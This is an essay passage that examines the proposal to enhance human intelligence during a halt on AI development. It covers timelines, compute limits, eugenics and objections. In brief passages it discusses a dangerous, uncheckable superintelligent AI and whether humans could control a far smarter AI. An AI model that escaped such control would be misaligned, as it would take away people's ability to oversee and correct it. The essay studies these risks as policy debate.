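Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann would do better. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight hints, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. The enhanced researchers would still make mistakes, but they would no longer expect an idea to work when it won't. IQ tests don't measure this ability. If it doesn't improve along with IQ, as Muehlhauser feared, selecting embryos for IQ might produce people who invent cleverer theories that are still wrong.

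They reject having AI solve alignment instead. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. In their view, humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned", since even the smartest share most people's basic social motives.

A second page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, asks biotechnology researchers, investors and policymakers to get in touch. It says that smarter people might design better treaties and institutions even if they never solved alignment. It presents augmentation as the most promising of several options, though one that may not work.

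### How this fits with his warnings of 2009

Yudkowsky already favored augmenting humans when he wrote "Growing Up is Hard", and objected only to people who thought it would be easy. Since then he has mainly changed his opinion of AI. Nobody has built the provably correct AI that he preferred in 2009, and by 2023 he thought a very intelligent AI had no realistic chance of turning out well, whereas smarter people had some chance. Augmentation could therefore be as dangerous as he thought in 2009 and still be the better option.

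Yudkowsky and Soares also have a more modest goal than upgrading people all the way to superintelligence. They want slow, limited enhancement that keeps the ordinary design of the brain and stops once people can design a safe AI. That would avoid most of the risk that Yudkowsky expected to build up over a long series of changes.

In 2006 Yudkowsky dismissed a halt to AI because everyone would have to agree to it. In 2023 he still thought a halt was very unlikely, but he decided to ask for one after friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it.

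Yudkowsky seems to think the brain is as hard to modify as ever. In 2023 an interviewer imagined breeding people to be both friendlier and more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that selecting for one trait changes others too, as any textbook on animal breeding explains. He said that people nicer than anyone who has ever lived would be outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle, and that "weird stuff will happen to those people". He also called uploading quite dangerous, though less deadly than AI.

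His old warning still partly applies to the new plan. A mind one or two steps beyond Einstein's would probably need a brain outside the range that evolution has tested. A more cautious program could produce many more people as able as today's best scientists without leaving that range, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's best scientists are good enough. Nobody knows whether any level of intelligence is both high enough for the task and safe for the brain.

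### The calendar

A child born from an embryo selected or edited in 2028 will turn 20 in about 2048. A commenter on *New cause area*, an essay recommending augmentation as a cause for donors, estimated that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. If it took 25 years, a further ten years of alignment work would end in about 2063.

Even that is optimistic, because the embryo screening now on sale adds only a few IQ points. Stronger methods need a reliable way to turn edited stem cells into embryos, eggs or sperm. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's podcast interview, the head of a gene-editing company estimated in January 2025 that the technology to create healthy "supergeniuses" was five to eight years away. The same person complained that a promising project to make embryos from stem cells couldn't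 raise $4 million for tests on primates.

| Embryos selected or edited | Age 20 | Age 25 | After ten years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, with present methods and small gains | 2048 | 2053 | 2063 |
| 2033, the late end of the company head's estimate | 2053 | 2058 | 2068 |
| 2045, if strong methods take much longer | 2065 | 2070 | 2080 |

Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed the work. That is before anyone could select the embryo in the first row. MIRI gave a wider range in *The Problem*, where it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Twenty years from now, a child from a 2028 embryo would be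 about 18.

If AI development stopped in 2027, the halt would have to last 21 years to produce any enhanced adults, and 36 years to give them a decade to work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, writing that augmentation is not a plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032 and that it can't run alongside AI development. They want many enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on the problem without the pressure of an arms race.

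A halt also gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. In 2023 Yudkowsky pointed out that under a fixed limit on computing power, AI would keep improving as algorithms improved, so he wanted the limit to fall over time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every three years, governments would have to lower the limit by a factor of 128 after 21 years and about 4,100 after 36 to keep AI at the same level. Inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of computers.

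Methods that work on adults would shorten the wait, because an enhanced scientist could return to work within months. *We have to Upgrade* recommends brain–computer interfaces for this reason, as its author expected people to lose control of AI in about six years. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a supporter of augmentation says brain implants and signaling molecules could in theory be much faster than changing embryos. But no implant or gene edit has yet made a healthy adult more intelligent.

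Faster methods may also bring back the danger that the plan is meant to avoid. One participant in the 2025 discussion argued that if engineers could connect neurons to silicon that thinks usefully, the silicon would itself be a superintelligent AI. The company head worried about uploads, which could make a million copies of themselves in hours. Genetically enhanced people grow up at the ordinary speed, so they would mature too late for the current AI race, but everyone else could keep up with them much more easily.

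Some advocates think there may be enough time without a halt. *FAQ*, a defense of engineering the genes of future children, calls the early arrival of AI a very common objection. According to the critic on *New cause area*, that essay argues that bringing augmentation forward by ten years would reduce the risk substantially even if it would otherwise take 40 or 50 years. The size of the reduction depends on the yearly chance that dangerous AI arrives. If it is 3%, the chance of getting through 50 years without dangerous AI is about 22%, compared with about 30% for 40 years, so saving ten years adds about 8 percentage points. But at 20% a year, the chance of getting through even 40 years is about one in 7,500, so saving ten years hardly matters.

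### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the former MIRI researcher who compared methods of augmentation, takes up this objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. His first reason for thinking that augmentation reduces the risk is that Yudkowsky says so, which is the kind of deference Garfinkel warned against. He then applies the reversal test, arguing that making people less intelligent would not make AI safer, so making them more intelligent probably would. Muehlhauser's analysis gives a reason to doubt the premise, since less intelligent researchers would also take longer to build AI.

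His argument from difficulty is better. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but an operation that helps requires a great deal of knowledge. Similarly, companies can learn to build powerful AI by trial and error, whereas a superintelligence has to be safe the first time. Extra intelligence should help most with problems that people can't solve by practice. However, even if enhanced people were relatively better at safety, they might still find the missing ideas for powerful AI before they solved it.

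Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter leaders of AI companies to see the danger sooner, much as someone who understands exponential growth takes the first thousand cases of a pandemic seriously. He admits, though, that very intelligent people can deceive themselves. He also thinks that if many obviously brilliant people condemned AI research, those doing it would find it harder to continue. But companies kept building more powerful systems after many senior researchers endorsed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

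He also argues that millions of geniuses could cure diseases and create wealth, which would leave less reason to gamble on AI. One critic replied that people are building AI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper than human experts and available sooner, not because they fear a shortage of geniuses.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a broader version of the objection. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* reports that they feared growing knowledge would eventually let a single malicious person kill everyone, and cognitive enhancement would make this possible sooner. Like Benson-Tilsen, they start from the fact that harm is easier than help, but they reach the opposite conclusion. If one successful attack is enough, it does little good that most enhanced people are working on defenses.

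A halt to AI would weaken the objection as it applies to AI, since smarter people could not legally train more powerful systems. But they might discover how to build such systems on computers too small for inspectors to find. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of that augmentation might increase the risk, and asks readers for any he missed.

### Values and mental health

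In 2009 one LessWrong reader argued that raising intelligence would damage people's values because the brain isn't designed for upgrades. Another replied that a gain of 15 IQ points would not do this. The reply is convincing for gains of that size, since people often differ by 15 points and still have recognizably similar values. It offers little evidence about minds beyond the present human range.

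Sharing human values also does not make someone trustworthy, since tyrants are human too. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is reasonable to worry that the enhanced researchers might seize power. They think the problem is manageable if the researchers are visibly kind from the start, become smarter only slowly and work in a well-designed institution. But smarter people may also be better at appearing kind. The head of the gene-editing company had a similar worry about manipulation, and suggested editing embryos to reduce sociopathic tendencies. However, the genes behind personality interact in complicated ways, so finding the right edits would require much larger studies.

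Another participant in the 2025 discussion had suffered from psychosis and thought that their strong analytical abilities had made their delusions more elaborate and terrifying. The company head replied that mental illness generally becomes less common as IQ rises. That is reassuring about people within the ordinary range, but Yudkowsky's 2009 warning was about brains outside it.

### Unequal access and eugenics

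*Smarter humans, not artificial intellegence* predicts that genetic enhancement will be too expensive to affect whole populations and will become another advantage that the rich can buy. Benson-Tilsen's argument also depends on wide access, because he thinks the majority can usually restrain a dangerous minority but might not be able to restrain a small group with sole access to enhancement.

No way of distributing the technology fully resolves both the fairness and the safety objections. Public funding could make access fairer, but it would also enhance people who want to build powerful AI. Keeping the technology for safety researchers would avoid that, but it would create the "sinister elite" that Vinge's reader feared.

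Another concern is the history of eugenics. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilized more than 60,000 people, many of them labeled "feeble-minded", and Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000. Genetic Literacy Project's *Should we strive to engineer better humans* (2018) describes using iterated embryo selection to defend against existential risk as a kind of eugenics. Advocates usually answer that the old programs relied on force, whereas parents would now choose for themselves.

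That is an important difference, but the safety plan could weaken it. A government that thought human survival depended on producing geniuses would have a strong motive to pressure parents. The children might also face pressure to do the work planners had in mind for them. One reader of Muehlhauser's 2013 analysis suggested that MIRI pay for its employees to use genetic enhancement and that those employees raise their children to care about friendly AI. In 1996 Yudkowsky had at least wanted children to consent to their own enhancement, which an embryo cannot do. The program would need many more children than researchers if the children are to be free to choose other careers.

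### Those who would not halt AI

Some people accept that alignment is hard but see no need for smarter humans. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought alignment was probably about as difficult as other technical fields, and that progress had been slow because the field was young and had a small budget. He or she supported a halt to give ordinary researchers more time. Another doubted that more time would help, because researchers need data from increasingly advanced AI to find out which of their ideas are wrong. A third thought aligning the kind of AI that companies are likely to build was more realistic than stopping them from building it.

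The participant who wanted more data also asked why anyone should expect a person with an IQ of 200 to control a far more intelligent AI. A supporter of alignment research replied that the aim is to design an AI that wants the right things and so does not need controlling. This answers the question about control but does not address the need for data. If a theory of alignment has to be tested on very powerful AI, neither geniuses nor a long halt can replace those tests.

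A halt could itself be dangerous. The same critic feared that modern technology might make dictatorships like North Korea's permanent, and that they could spread to much of the world over several decades. The Intelligence Curse warns that strict controls on AI after a catastrophe would centralize power and help authoritarian governments. It instead recommends technology that defends against AI disasters. The company head replied that the world has become more democratic over time, and that even a perfectly aligned AI would probably give its owners the power of dictators.

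Yudkowsky's terms for a halt give critics some reason for concern. He wrote in 2023 that governments should fear a violation of the halt more than a shooting war between nations. He and Soares now invite opponents of human enhancement to support the halt anyway, and to argue later about whether governments should ban enhancement or subsidize it.
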